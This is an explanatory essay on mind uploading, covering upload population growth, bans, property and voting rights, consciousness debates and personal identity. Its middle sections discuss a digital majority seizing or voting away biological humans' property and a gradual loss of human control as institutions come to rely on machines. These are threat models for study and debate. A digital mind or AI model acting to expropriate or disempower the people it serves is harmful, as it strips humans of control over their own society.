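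Growing at 3 per cent a year for that long would be difficult. With 28 years between generations, each generation would have to be 2.3 times the size of the last, so women would need to have about 4.9 children each. If a fifth of the children left to upload or to live like everybody else, women would need to have about 6.1. The Amish in North America have grown at roughly this rate for decades, but they live in a rich country that protects them and buys what they make. Growth would also have to stop eventually, because another 200 years at 3 per cent would produce 3.3 trillion people, far more than the Earth could plausibly feed.

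Refusing to upload is therefore a much better way to preserve biological humanity than to preserve its share of the population. To keep that share high, refusers would have to limit what everyone else did.

### Whether a ban could last for centuries

A ban might cover scanning, copying or both. Surveillance might be fairly easy in the early decades, though Hanson expects it to be very difficult. Making a first upload would take thousands of microscopes, and running it on hardware like today's would take 20,000 chips and 14 megawatts. Inspectors could find an operation that large about as easily as they find a uranium enrichment plant, and after 80 years only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But if chips became 40,000 times more efficient, an upload would use 350 watts, like a powerful desktop computer. Police would then have to find copies in ordinary buildings. A ban on scanning alone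 would no longer be enough, because anyone with a stolen copy of one mind could make more without scanning a brain.

Time is also a problem. Suppose each of 200 countries has a one in 10,000 chance per year of abandoning the ban. The chance that all of them keep it for 300 years is

0.9999^(200 × 300) = 0.25 per cent

This makes a lasting ban look harder than it is, because countries don't decide independently. A powerful alliance could punish the first country to break the ban, which would deter others. Countries might also break it together, for example if each side in a war feared that the other was copying engineers.

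A ban doesn't have to be perfect if digital minds multiply slowly. At 10 per cent growth a year, a country that cheated for ten years would have 2.7 times as many uploads as it started with, and its neighbours could still respond. If numbers doubled every month, 1,000 uploads could become more than a trillion in 30 months, so the ban would have to work almost without interruption.

It seems quite possible that a ban would hold for several decades, particularly if it began before there were many uploads. It seems unlikely to hold everywhere for three centuries without a world government or something close to it. Governments would find it much harder to introduce a ban late, because they would have to switch off millions of existing minds or persuade them to stop making copies.

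### What biological humans would own

In Hanson's scenario, biological humans lose their jobs but live comfortably away from the digital cities, like retired people living on investments. They start out owning everything, and the economy grows so fast that even a shrinking share makes them rich. Hanson advises anyone who wants to survive the change to hold assets that don't depend on their wages. He describes biological humans as marginal to this world and says digital minds would be grateful to them but not respect them.

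Caplan calls this a bizarre use of "marginalised" in his review on Econlib. He argues that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginalised, even if none of them ever ran a company. He asks in a later post there whether anyone should feel sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble cars themselves.

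Hanson answered that he had taken his wording from people at his talks, who complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action. He agreed that biological humans could own most of the digital economy "for a while", and so could decide how to spend what it produced beyond its own upkeep. The important disagreement is therefore how long this ownership would last.

In a 2011 Econlib post, Caplan summed up what the two agreed on as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that growing populations make people richer, while Thomas Malthus argued that they push wages down to subsistence. In this view, biological humans would prosper because they own land, capital and machines as well as their own labour.

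Biological humans could be very rich on average while many of them depended on charity or the state, a problem Caplan's readers noticed. Billions of people today own almost nothing apart from their ability to work, and wages would fall to the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a person needs to live. Land would also become expensive, so someone who owned a house and a field might be safe while a tenant could not pay the rent.

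Even the rich might see their share disappear. Suppose that biological humans start with 90 per cent of all wealth and digital minds with 10 per cent, and that all wealth earns 10 per cent a year. Digital owners reinvest everything, while biological owners spend part of their returns on food, houses and holidays. If they spend half, their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year, and the biological share of wealth after t years is

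share = 1 / (1 + (1/9) × e^((0.10 − 0.05)t))

This is the same formula as for the biological share of the population, with wealth in place of people.

| Part of returns that biological owners spend | Years until they own half | Years until they own 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 | 679 |
| 25% | 88 | 272 |
| 50% | 44 | 136 |
| All | 22 | 68 |

If biological humans spend half, they own one per cent of the world after 136 years, but their total wealth has grown about 890-fold. If their numbers have stayed the same, the average person is about 890 times as rich. Hanson and Caplan could both cite this as support. If digital wealth doubled every month and biological wealth every two months, the same change would take about 20 months.

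Caplan could object that digital workers on subsistence wages would have nothing to reinvest, so the returns would go to the owners of the hardware, who at first would be biological. Very rich people also tend to save most of their income, which would put them near the top of the table. Biological owners' share would erode only if some digital minds had capital, and those would most likely be rich people who had uploaded and been allowed to keep their property.

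Uploading by the rich would speed up the decline in biological people's share of wealth, because the rich would take their wealth with them. Suppose biological owners spend half their returns, and 2 per cent of their remaining wealth moves each year with people who upload. Their share would fall to one per cent after about 79 years, compared with 136 years if no wealth moved this way. If wealthy people are keener to upload than others, the biological population would also become poorer on average.

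### Whether a digital majority would respect property

These calculations assume that owners keep what they own. Hanson expects this because workers today don't kill retired people and take their savings. Doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems that everyone relies on, and many workers have retired parents or friends. He hopes digital minds would leave biological humans and their property alone for the same reasons, and he recommends mixing human and digital institutions so that nobody could easily attack one without damaging the other.

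He admits that the analogy has an obvious weakness. Workers expect to grow old, so they have an interest in how society treats the old, but no digital mind expects to become biological. He answers that digital minds would also retire when they could no longer compete with younger ones, and would then be just as vulnerable.

Caplan thinks this argument fails because generations of digital minds pass so quickly. He calculates on Econlib that if each generation has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing biological humans' property, the chance of expropriation is about 40 per cent a year.

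That figure implies roughly 100 generations a year:

1 − 0.995^100 = 39 per cent

If uploads run a thousand times faster than humans and a generation lasts 25 years of their experience, 40 generations pass in a calendar year, and the risk to biological owners over that year is 18 per cent. Slower uploads would make these owners much safer. At five times human speed, 60 generations would take 300 calendar years, and the total risk over that period would be 26 per cent.

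The weak part of this argument is its assumption that every generation faces the same risk, however long the property system has lasted. A system that has lasted for 50 generations may be more secure than a new one, because more contracts and institutions depend on it. It may also be less secure, if memories of human parents and friends have faded. Caplan chose the 0.5 per cent figure for illustration, and no one has a good way to estimate the real one. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, and that he could say little about what happened after the first year or two.

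Caplan doesn't expect a violent end, because he thinks employers would copy docile people, who would pose no serious threat. But researchers have found more approval of mind uploading among people who score high on Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others for personal gain. Those people might be over-represented among volunteers, although employers would still choose whom to copy.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add other minorities that societies protect at considerable expense, including disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The rhinos are a mixed precedent, since only two females of the northern subspecies were left by 2018. One of Caplan's readers made a gloomier comparison to the Neanderthals, who disappeared after our species spread into their territory.

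Landowning classes may be the closest historical parallel, since they also lived off their property while a growing majority did the work. Britain's aristocrats lost most of their political power over about a century, but many families kept their estates. Russia's aristocrats lost theirs within months of the 1917 revolution. Whether a minority keeps its property seems to depend a lot on whether the majority can change the law peacefully and whether that majority has something to lose from disorder.

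### Votes that voters can manufacture

A digital majority could take biological humans' property peacefully and legally by voting to tax it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would give an enormous digital majority control over government payments and the property system.

Copying also makes elections easy to buy. If an hour of running a copy cost 50 cents, a rich upload could add a million voters on polling day for $500,000 and switch them off afterwards. Requiring copies to have existed for some time before they vote would help, but a candidate could get around this by making them a few years earlier.

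Welfare has the same problem. Suppose governments spent a fifth of today's world output, or $23 trillion a year, on an equal basic income for eight billion people. Each would receive about $2,900 a year. If 792 billion digital minds also had an equal claim, each recipient would get about $29 a year. Output would have to grow a hundredfold to restore the original amount. Biological humans could not live on $29 a year, though digital minds might.

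Shulman and Bostrom test possible remedies by asking whether people would accept the same rule for themselves. They argue that societies would certainly regulate reproduction if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, and that if people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that the richest could not win elections by creating the most voters. Restrictions that would be fair in those cases may also be fair for digital minds.

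Their first suggestion is that a person who makes copies should share one vote with them. An upload with 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy. Hanson also thinks one vote per copy works badly. He considers it feasible to weight votes by speed, although someone would have to monitor closely how fast each mind ran. An upload's cost is roughly proportional to its speed, so one fast upload would get as many votes as several slow copies that cost the same in total. Copying would therefore bring no advantage.

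These rules would have very different consequences. The table shows them in a population of 10 billion biological voters and 990 billion uploads, where each upload is a copy of one of 1,000 people and runs at five times human speed.

| Voting rule | Biological humans' share of votes |
|---|---|
| One vote per running copy | 1% |
| Votes in proportion to speed | 0.2% |
| Copies share the original person's vote | 99.99999% |

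Vote-sharing protects biological humans almost completely but gives nearly everyone else almost no say. This looks reasonable for copies an hour old, but much less so for copies that have lived apart for 50 years. The rule also doesn't settle what to do about artificial minds, which have no original person's vote to share. Speed-weighting stops people from gaining votes by splitting themselves up, but in effect gives votes to whoever can pay for hardware.

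Other remedies limit the number of digital minds directly. Parents could post a bond large enough to support any new mind they created. If running a mind cost $4,300 a year and investments returned 4 per cent, the bond would be about $108,000. This would prevent a population of destitute copies, though a rich person or a profitable company could still create millions. A quota of reproductive permits would be stricter. If governments let the digital population grow by only 1 per cent a year, 1,000 uploads would take about 2,070 years to outnumber 10 billion biological humans by 99 to 1. But permits would need the same worldwide enforcement as a ban.

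Shulman and Bostrom also consider agreeing in advance to give 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. They think this could be very good for both, because advanced technology would make the total astronomically large. But today, 0.01 per cent of world output is $11.5 billion a year, or $1.44 per person. Output would have to grow 10,000-fold before that share was worth as much as the whole economy is now, which would take about 130 years at 7 per cent a year. Biological humans would be foolish to accept such a split without a guaranteed minimum until then.

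An agreement doesn't help if the majority can later cancel it, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it and would design their successors to want the same. They worry that this would manufacture consent. Many people who teach children to respect their elders would object to engineering that respect into the children's genes. But whoever builds an artificial mind has to give it some preferences, and a light preference for leaving biological humans alone might never cause it inner conflict.

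This solution suits artificial minds much better than uploads, which would already have preferences of their own. Hanson assumes that engineers could adjust uploads only in limited ways. Governments might instead license copies only of people who already supported biological humans' rights, though the copies could later change their minds.

*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a reply to a later list of proposals by Bostrom and Shulman, argues that this general approach is too conservative because it tries to adapt something like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which the declaration's basic concepts may no longer apply. If minds could merge, pause or share memories, it would be hard to decide who counts as one voter. The objection is weaker for the first generations of uploads, who would still think of themselves as people and might want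 familiar rules.

### Whether institutions would serve people they didn't need

Biological humans could keep their property and their votes and still lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how artificial intelligence could cause this, and its argument applies to any digital workforce that replaces human labour.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, refuse orders or leave. Ideas spread only if people repeat them. If machines did all of this more cheaply, companies and governments would have much less reason to care what people wanted, even if nobody had planned a takeover and each replacement had seemed sensible at the time.

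Biological humans who lost influence in one area would then lose it in others. Companies that earned most of their money from digital customers would lobby for laws that suited those customers. Governments that depended on those companies for taxes would have good reason to agree. Digital writers and advisers could make the new laws seem natural, and voters might approve them. By the time biological humans noticed their loss of influence, they might have no way to regain it.

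Oil-rich countries provide some evidence for the mechanism. Rulers funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and many have allowed their citizens little political power. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. If Norway is a good guide, biological humans should strengthen their institutions as much as possible before their labour loses its value.

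Caplan's example of shareholders suggests a different reply. Shareholders control companies without being useful to them, and pensioners have considerable influence over governments they no longer work for. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that shareholders rely on courts and police, and pensioners on the support of younger relatives. Both groups' legal rights are effective because people the government does need are willing to defend them.

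Machines might also help people protect themselves. If everyone had a capable and loyal digital adviser, people could see the danger coming and agree on rules to prevent it. But competition could still defeat these efforts. A country that left decisions to slow biological voters might fall behind one that didn't, and its citizens might reluctantly give up control too.

Uploads should care more about biological humans than other machines would, at least at first. They would remember having bodies, and many would have children or parents who were still biological. A government of uploads might therefore keep looking after biological humans long after it stopped needing them. That protection would depend more on the uploads' affection than on any power biological humans held, and it would last only as long as later copies continued to care.

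## Whether uploads would be conscious

If uploads felt nothing, each person who uploaded would in effect have died, and if nearly everybody uploaded, a world full of apparently happy people could contain almost no happiness. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "Disneyland without children" to describe a society with marvellous technology and nobody there to enjoy it.

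Being conscious here means having experiences, such as the taste of coffee or the pain of a headache. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that works and behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. It would pull its hand from a hot stove and complain of pain without feeling any.

A civilisation could replace its conscious members with unconscious uploads without anyone meaning harm. If digital life were more comfortable than biological life, and most people believed that uploads were conscious, most would probably choose to upload. Uploads, rather than biological humans, would also settle other star systems. If uploads were not conscious, the universe would be full of activity but contain almost no experience.

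How bad this would be depends on how the biological share fell. If copying added 990 billion zombies to 10 billion biological humans, as many people as before would be enjoying their lives, perhaps with zombies doing their work. In the earlier example of conversion with low birth rates, only 210 million biological humans would remain, so the number of conscious people would have fallen by 98 per cent. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering might not object to that fall.

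The opposite mistake could be just as serious. If uploads were conscious but their owners thought they weren't, the owners could torment billions of them without feeling guilty.

### The replacement argument

Functionalists think that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and interact, not on what they are made of. If they are right, a sufficiently accurate upload would be conscious. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that if functionalism is false, a brain emulation could work perfectly without being conscious.

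Functionalism implies that a group of people could create a mind by acting out the workings of a brain, with people in place of neurons. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China doing this and thought it bizarre that a group mind would result. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replied that it seems just as bizarre for a mass of neurons to create a mind, and yet it does. To get past this clash of intuitions, he considered what would happen if a brain gradually became a machine.

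Suppose that functionalism is wrong and a silicon copy of a person's brain would feel nothing. A surgeon replaces one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron would have, then replaces the rest one by one until only chips are left. Each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaced, so the person talks and behaves normally throughout.

The person has rich experiences before any neurons are replaced and, by assumption, none after the replacement is complete. The experiences must either vanish suddenly or fade. If they vanish suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules of one, could end all of the person's visual experience. No known fundamental law of nature works so abruptly, and the point at which it happened would be arbitrary.

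If the experiences fade, at some stage they must be faint but not gone. Chalmers calls the person at this stage Joe, and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe admires the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he sees dull pink and brown. He complains about the noise, but hears only a distant rumble. He reasons as well as anybody, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing and can't find out. Chalmers considers it far more plausible that Joe's experiences never faded, in which case the finished silicon brain is conscious too.

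The philosopher John Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might know what was happening. He would try to shout that he was going blind, but hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers answers that this new belief, and the horror that comes with it, would have to exist somewhere in the brain. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, so they cannot account for the change, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute it to the chips.

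Chalmers's second version of the argument also addresses whether a silicon brain would have the same kind of experiences as the original. If silicon and neurons produced different colour experiences, a surgeon could install a silicon backup for a small part of someone's visual system, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch repeatedly would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. But the person would notice no change, even while staring at the apple, because the rest of the brain would receive identical signals.

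Chalmers offers these as arguments about plausibility, not as proof. He also thinks zombies are logically possible, but not under the actual laws of nature.

### Where critics disagree

The argument assumes that rational, attentive people can't be badly wrong about their own experiences. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects this for cases like the switch. If the front of the brain receives the same signals from the back, it doesn't seem absurd that introspection would miss a real change. Block similarly objects that Chalmers assumes what he needs to prove, since anyone who thinks consciousness depends on biology should expect Joe's experiences to change.

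These critics are right that Joe's failure to notice is no evidence, because the story is set up so that he can't notice. But the molecules in everyone's neurons constantly change in ways that make no difference to how the neurons work. If experience can change without anyone noticing, as the critics claim, people can't be sure that their own isn't changing all the time.

Fading might also work differently from how Chalmers imagines it. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen relies partly on the idea that consciousness has vague boundaries, as baldness does. Halfway through the replacement, there might be no definite fact about whether Joe was conscious. He would then be a borderline case rather than a clearly conscious man who was mistaken about the colours.

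Other critics doubt that chips could do everything neurons do. The neuroscientist Anil Seth describes several of their examples in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes straight through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which a chip would not need to do. If the person's behaviour changed as chips replaced their neurons, there would be no reason to expect their consciousness to stay the same.

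Chalmers can accept all this, because his principle covers only systems that have the same organisation. Mogensen notes that the principle would still be true even if only living neural tissue could have that organisation. So this objection mainly concerns whether an accurate upload is possible. It would be much weaker if modellers could reproduce a person's behaviour over many years while ignoring nitric oxide.

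An upload also differs from Joe in that its neurons might not exist as separate parts of the machine. If 20,000 ordinary chips ran an emulation of 86 billion neurons, each chip would handle about 4.3 million. Chalmers extends his argument to such cases by imagining tiny people in place of the neurons, who gradually take over one another's jobs and keep written records until one person does all the work. He thinks the system as a whole would still be conscious, although that person would not have its experiences. Someone could reasonably accept the original argument but not this extension.

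Uploads that engineers simplified to save money might be less likely to be conscious than detailed ones. Chalmers's argument covers them only if they keep enough of the brain's organisation, and no one knows how much is enough. The argument also leaves open whether a large change in speed could alter experience, because a surgeon can't swap a very fast circuit into a normal brain.

### Consciousness as a property of living things

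Searle thinks that running a program could never be enough to produce a mind. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a huge rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce perfect answers without understanding a word. Searle argues that computers likewise manipulate symbols that mean nothing to them.

Many philosophers reply that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of the system, and that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle's more persuasive point is that a simulation usually lacks the physical powers of what it simulates. A simulated rainstorm, for example, doesn't get anything wet. If brains produce consciousness through their biology, as stomachs digest food, then a simulated brain would not be conscious.

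But a simulated calculator really does add, because addition depends only on getting from the inputs to the right output. The analogy with rain therefore doesn't show whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition.

Seth tries to explain why consciousness might be more like rain. He thinks the brain constantly predicts what is causing the signals it receives, and that what people perceive is its best guess. The brain makes similar predictions about the inside of the body to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits, and he links emotions to this work of staying alive. Single cells do something similar when they maintain and rebuild themselves. A computer doesn't rebuild itself, and its programs are separate from its hardware. Seth finds no such separation in the brain, so he doubts that anyone could extract the part that matters for consciousness and run it elsewhere.

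Seth's argument explains well why human experience is so full of hunger, fear and pain, but it is less convincing as an account of what every conscious being must have. Consciousness could have evolved because it helped animals survive, and it might still be possible in something that had no need to keep itself alive. Seth acknowledges that his case may be "wrong altogether".

### Integrated information theory

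Integrated information theory rules out conscious uploads on ordinary computers because of the computers' physical structure, regardless of whether consciousness requires life. The theory measures consciousness by Φ (phi), which is roughly how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do if the system were divided into separate pieces. Φ depends on the physical connections between the parts, and the program affects it only through the physical states it puts them in.

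A network in which signals travel only forwards has a Φ of zero, yet it can in principle produce the same outputs from the same inputs as a network with loops. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that an unconscious system could therefore reproduce any behaviour.

In *Consciousness* (2014), the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch conclude that even a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a very small example, in which researchers modelled a standard computer simulating a simple integrated system. They found that the computer's own causal structure was completely different from the system's.

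A supporter of this theory could agree with Chalmers about Joe, as long as the surgeon connected the chips the same way the neurons had been connected. They would disagree once one processor took over the work of millions of neurons.

The theory is very controversial, partly because it implies that some extremely simple devices are slightly conscious. People who find that absurd have a reason to reject it, but Chalmers's own view that a brain made of water pipes could be conscious is open to the same objection.

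### Uploads on other hardware

Several of these views would allow conscious uploads on the right kind of machine.

| What consciousness depends on | Upload on ordinary chips | Hardware that might work |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation (functionalism) | Conscious, if detailed enough | Anything that can run the emulation |
| The brain's causal powers (Searle) | Not conscious | A machine with the same powers |
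| Integrated information | Almost no experience | Chips with physical connections like a brain's |
| Continuous processes, such as electrical fields | Probably not conscious | Analogue chips that reproduce those processes |
| Life | Not conscious | Something alive, though not necessarily carbon-based |

Engineers already make simple brain-like chips, some of which use less energy than ordinary ones, so firms might run uploads on them just to save money. But if ordinary chips were cheaper, firms might use those instead, and neither employers nor customers could tell from an upload's work whether it was conscious. Uploads who worried about losing consciousness might refuse to move to cheaper chips, if they had any say.

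This kind of hardware could also slow the growth of the upload population. A program can be duplicated in moments, but someone would have to build a new physical brain for each copy. Large numbers of retired copies could not take turns running on a few chips.

### Agar's wager

People would have to decide whether to upload before philosophers had settled whether uploads would be conscious. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) argues that they should refuse, even if they think uploads are probably conscious. He calls this argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument that a doubter should bet that God exists.

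Someone who refuses a destructive scan stays alive whether or not uploads are conscious. Someone who accepts one gets a longer and more capable life if uploads are conscious, and dies if they aren't. If a person is 80 per cent confident that computers can think, Agar considers the remaining 20 per cent chance of death much too high.

His argument depends on refusal to upload being an attractive option. He expects that by the time uploading works, medicine will already be able to keep biological people young and healthy for centuries, because curing diseases looks easier than copying a brain. Uploading might offer far greater powers, but he doubts that people would value them in proportion. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average.

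Suppose someone values their biological future at 100, death at zero, and life as a conscious upload at V. If they are 80 per cent confident that the upload would be conscious, uploading is worth 0.8 × V on average, so it is the better choice only if V is more than 125. A healthy person who expected to live for centuries might well not value life as an upload that highly. For someone with a few weeks to live, the biological future might be worth only 1, and uploading would be better if V were more than 1.25.

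Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill. He thinks few candidates will be terminally ill, but this assumes that medicine will extend life before uploading is available. If people still die at 80 or 90, almost everyone will eventually have little to lose. The wager would then mainly be a reason to upload late, though waiting is also risky because dementia or an accident could destroy the brain before it is scanned.

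In *Searle's wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy objects that "avoid anything that might kill you" can't guide decisions because it would rule out too many ordinary actions. He also thinks uploading is less likely to cause death than Agar supposes. The first objection works against a rule that forbids any risk, since people reasonably cross roads, but someone can reject that rule and still refuse a one-in-five chance of death. The disagreement is therefore about how likely uploading is to cause death.

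Agar's calculation also assumes that a conscious upload would be the same person as the one who was scanned, which is a separate question.

### What could count as evidence

The obvious test is to ask the first upload whether it is conscious. It would almost certainly say yes, but this should hardly change anyone's mind. An accurate emulation reproduces whatever processes in the brain make people say that they are conscious, so it would give the same answer whether it felt anything or not. Bayes' rule for updating beliefs makes this precise:

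odds after the report = odds before × P(report if conscious) / P(report if not conscious)

An upload would almost certainly say it was conscious whether or not it was, so someone who put the odds of consciousness at 4 to 1 before hearing the report should still put them at about 4 to 1 afterwards. An upload that was wrong about this need not be lying. Agar points out that it could examine its own mind, in whatever sense a machine can, and be completely convinced. A report that colours had turned grey would be more informative, but mainly as evidence of a copying error.

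Most people would probably believe an upload that claimed to be conscious, whether or not it was. Seth compares the impression that a machine is conscious to an optical illusion that persists even when the viewer knows it is an illusion. The impression would be especially hard to resist if the machine had a dead parent's voice and memories. Early volunteers would tend to be people who already thought uploads could be conscious, and their copies would inherit that belief.

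If a brain implant did exactly what the neurons had done, a person comparing their experiences before and after would report no difference, whichever theory of consciousness is true. So the comparison couldn't show which theory is right. Chalmers admits he knows in advance what someone with his switch would say. Implants could still show whether chips can fully replace neurons, which matters to critics who think they can't.

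Researchers can also test whether a brain's overall activity can be predicted without knowing its finer details, as a program's behaviour can be predicted without knowing about individual transistors. Seth describes mathematical tools for measuring this. If the details made little difference to the prediction, consciousness would be less likely to depend on them, though it still might.

Another approach is to find out which theory best explains consciousness in humans. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, yet people who lose it remain conscious, so a good theory has to explain why those neurons contribute so little to consciousness. Anaesthetics offer another test. The biochemist Nick Lane suggests that they work by disrupting mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. That would fit Seth's view, but it would also fit functionalism if neurons without energy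 simply stopped sending the right signals.

Expert surveys are a poor substitute for such tests. *AI and Consciousness*, a book draft by Schwitzgebel, cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 70 per cent expected conscious AI by 2100. The respondents were not specialists in consciousness and were not asked about uploads.

Even a complete theory of human consciousness might not settle whether uploads would be conscious. Every human brain is alive, has physical loops between its neurons, and has the functional organisation that functionalists consider essential. Studying humans therefore can't easily show which of these features consciousness requires. An upload on an ordinary computer would have the organisation without the life or the physical loops, but nobody could observe from outside whether it felt anything.

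## Whether an upload is the person who was scanned

Suppose that uploads are conscious, and that a woman called Maria pays a laboratory to scan her brain. The upload remembers her wedding and asks about her children, but it may be a different person from Maria. If she bought the scan to go on living, whether the upload is her matters to her as much as whether it is conscious.

Two copies of today's newspaper are exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity, but burning one leaves the other intact. Maria wants numerical identity, meaning that she and the upload are one person. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, explains why an accurate scan can't guarantee this. If he had a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, the twin would have the same kind of experiences, but anyone who shot Chalmers would still have killed him. An upload could likewise reproduce a brain's organisation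 perfectly and still be somebody else.

### Four procedures and the main theories

Most discussion of uploading is about scans that destroy the brain. A scan might also leave the original alive, though nobody knows how to do this in enough detail. In gradual replacement, tiny devices replace the neurons one at a time. People in the distant future might also reconstruct someone who has died from a preserved brain, or from medical scans, DNA, videos and letters. Chalmers thinks a superintelligent machine could reconstruct a person surprisingly well from such records.

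Biological theories hold that a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. Psychological theories hold that a person lasts as long as their memories, intentions and character continue, with earlier mental states causing later ones. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber (2025) distinguishes a narrow version of the psychological view, which requires the same brain to cause the later states, from a wide version, which accepts any cause, including a scanner. He considers the narrow version the closest to a standard view.

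The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should care about psychological connection rather than identity, and that one person can have this connection to two later people at once. Michael Cerullo goes further and thinks that a single stream of consciousness can branch and continue in both. Others believe that once Maria knows what the laboratory will copy and what it will destroy, there is no deeper fact for her to discover, and whether to call the result "Maria" is a matter of convention.

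| Theory | Destructive scan | Original left alive | Gradual replacement | Reconstruction long after death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological continuity | Death | Survives in the body only | Survives while the body lives | New person |
| Psychological continuity, same brain | Death | Survives in the body only | Survives | New person |
| Psychological continuity, any cause | Survives | No clear answer | Survives | Survives, if the records are good enough |
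| Parfit | About as good as survival | Both are about as good as survival | About as good as survival | About as good as survival, if the records are good enough |
| Branching | Continues in the upload | Continues in both | Continues | Continues, if enough of the mind is recovered |
| No deeper fact | Convention | Convention | Convention | Convention |

Philosophers disagree widely about these theories. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey in which 931 philosophers considered a teleporter that destroys a traveller and builds an exact copy from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. Among those who favoured a psychological theory, 67 per cent chose survival, compared with 12 per cent of those who favoured a biological one. The 2020 survey included a question about uploading itself, and about twice as many respondents chose death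 as survival.

This doubt makes Agar's wager less attractive to a healthy person. If Maria is 80 per cent confident that the upload would be conscious, and 50 per cent confident that a conscious upload would be her, her chance of surviving is 40 per cent. On the earlier scale, where her biological future was worth 100, life as an upload would have to be worth more than 250, instead of 125, to justify the risk.

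### The duplication problem

A technician who can load Maria's scan into one computer can also load it into two, perhaps one in London and one in Tokyo. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson uses a case like this to argue that neither upload would be Maria. If she were both, they would be the same person, but they aren't, because one can be asleep while the other is awake. There is also no reason to think she is one rather than the other. But if she is neither, it is hard to see how she could have survived as the London upload had it been the only one, since the technician would have made it in exactly the same way.

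The usual solution is a rule that a person survives only if no branching occurs, so Maria would survive one upload but not two. Olson finds this arbitrary, because the computer in Tokyo has no effect on the one in London. The rule also has the strange consequence that if Martians secretly scanned someone's brain and ran the result, that person would cease to exist and a new person would take their place in the same body, without anyone noticing, including the new person.

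The rule that a person survives only if she has exactly one successor would be disastrous for a population that grows by copying. If 990 billion uploads descend from 1,000 scanned people, each scanned person has on average 990 million successors, and under the rule none of the 1,000 has survived. An upload who wanted to live forever would have to stop anyone from ever running her backups.

Chalmers makes a similar argument with a single upload. Suppose a scan leaves Dave's body unharmed, so that the original, BioDave, exists alongside the upload, DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, killing BioDave can hardly turn DigiDave into Dave. So a destructive scan, which kills the original, doesn't preserve Dave either.

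One reply is that a person survives as whichever later person is their closest continuer. DigiDave, the upload, would then be Dave only when BioDave, the biological original, was gone. This gives comfortable answers, but it makes DigiDave's identity depend on what happens to somebody else's body.

Olson also asks how anyone could tell a resurrection from a replica. In his example, two societies devoted to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein own the same scan of his brain. The British one wants a replica to question, because it thinks the real man has suffered enough. The Austrian one wants Wittgenstein himself, to attract tourists. Both would have to follow the same steps, so if uploading can bring a person back, doing that is no different from making a new person who resembles him.

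Cerullo avoids these problems by accepting that Maria continues in both London and Tokyo. He points to brain surgery patients, who can lose either half of the brain and remain themselves. When surgeons cut the main connection between the halves, some tests suggest two centres of consciousness, though researchers still disagree about whether these patients have two minds. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, has published a defence of branching for scans that leave the original awake and alive.

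But the two Marias would not feel each other's pain, and one could die while the other lived, so branching does not make them one person in the ordinary sense. In practice, Maria would have reason to make much the same choices whether she accepted branching or Parfit's view, which doesn't require a stream of consciousness to be in two places.

Another option is to treat a person as something abstract. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading can work only if a mind is like a novel, which can exist in any number of copies. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* uses the related distinction between a type and its tokens, such as the word "the" and its many appearances on a page. Olson objects that people can't be patterns because they change, as when they wake up, get bored or fall asleep, and patterns don't. This objection seems strong. A person could instead be a particular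 copy of a pattern, since a copy can change, but then we again have to decide which copy is Maria.

Olson takes more seriously the idea that objects are spread out in time as well as space. On this view, the two Marias were two people all along who shared a past, like railway lines that share a track until they divide. He doubts that even this gives Maria a selfish reason to care about the uploads. He imagines kidnappers who will scan him, leave him unharmed, and then torture either him or the upload. Even if he were completely selfish, he says, he would much rather they tortured the upload.

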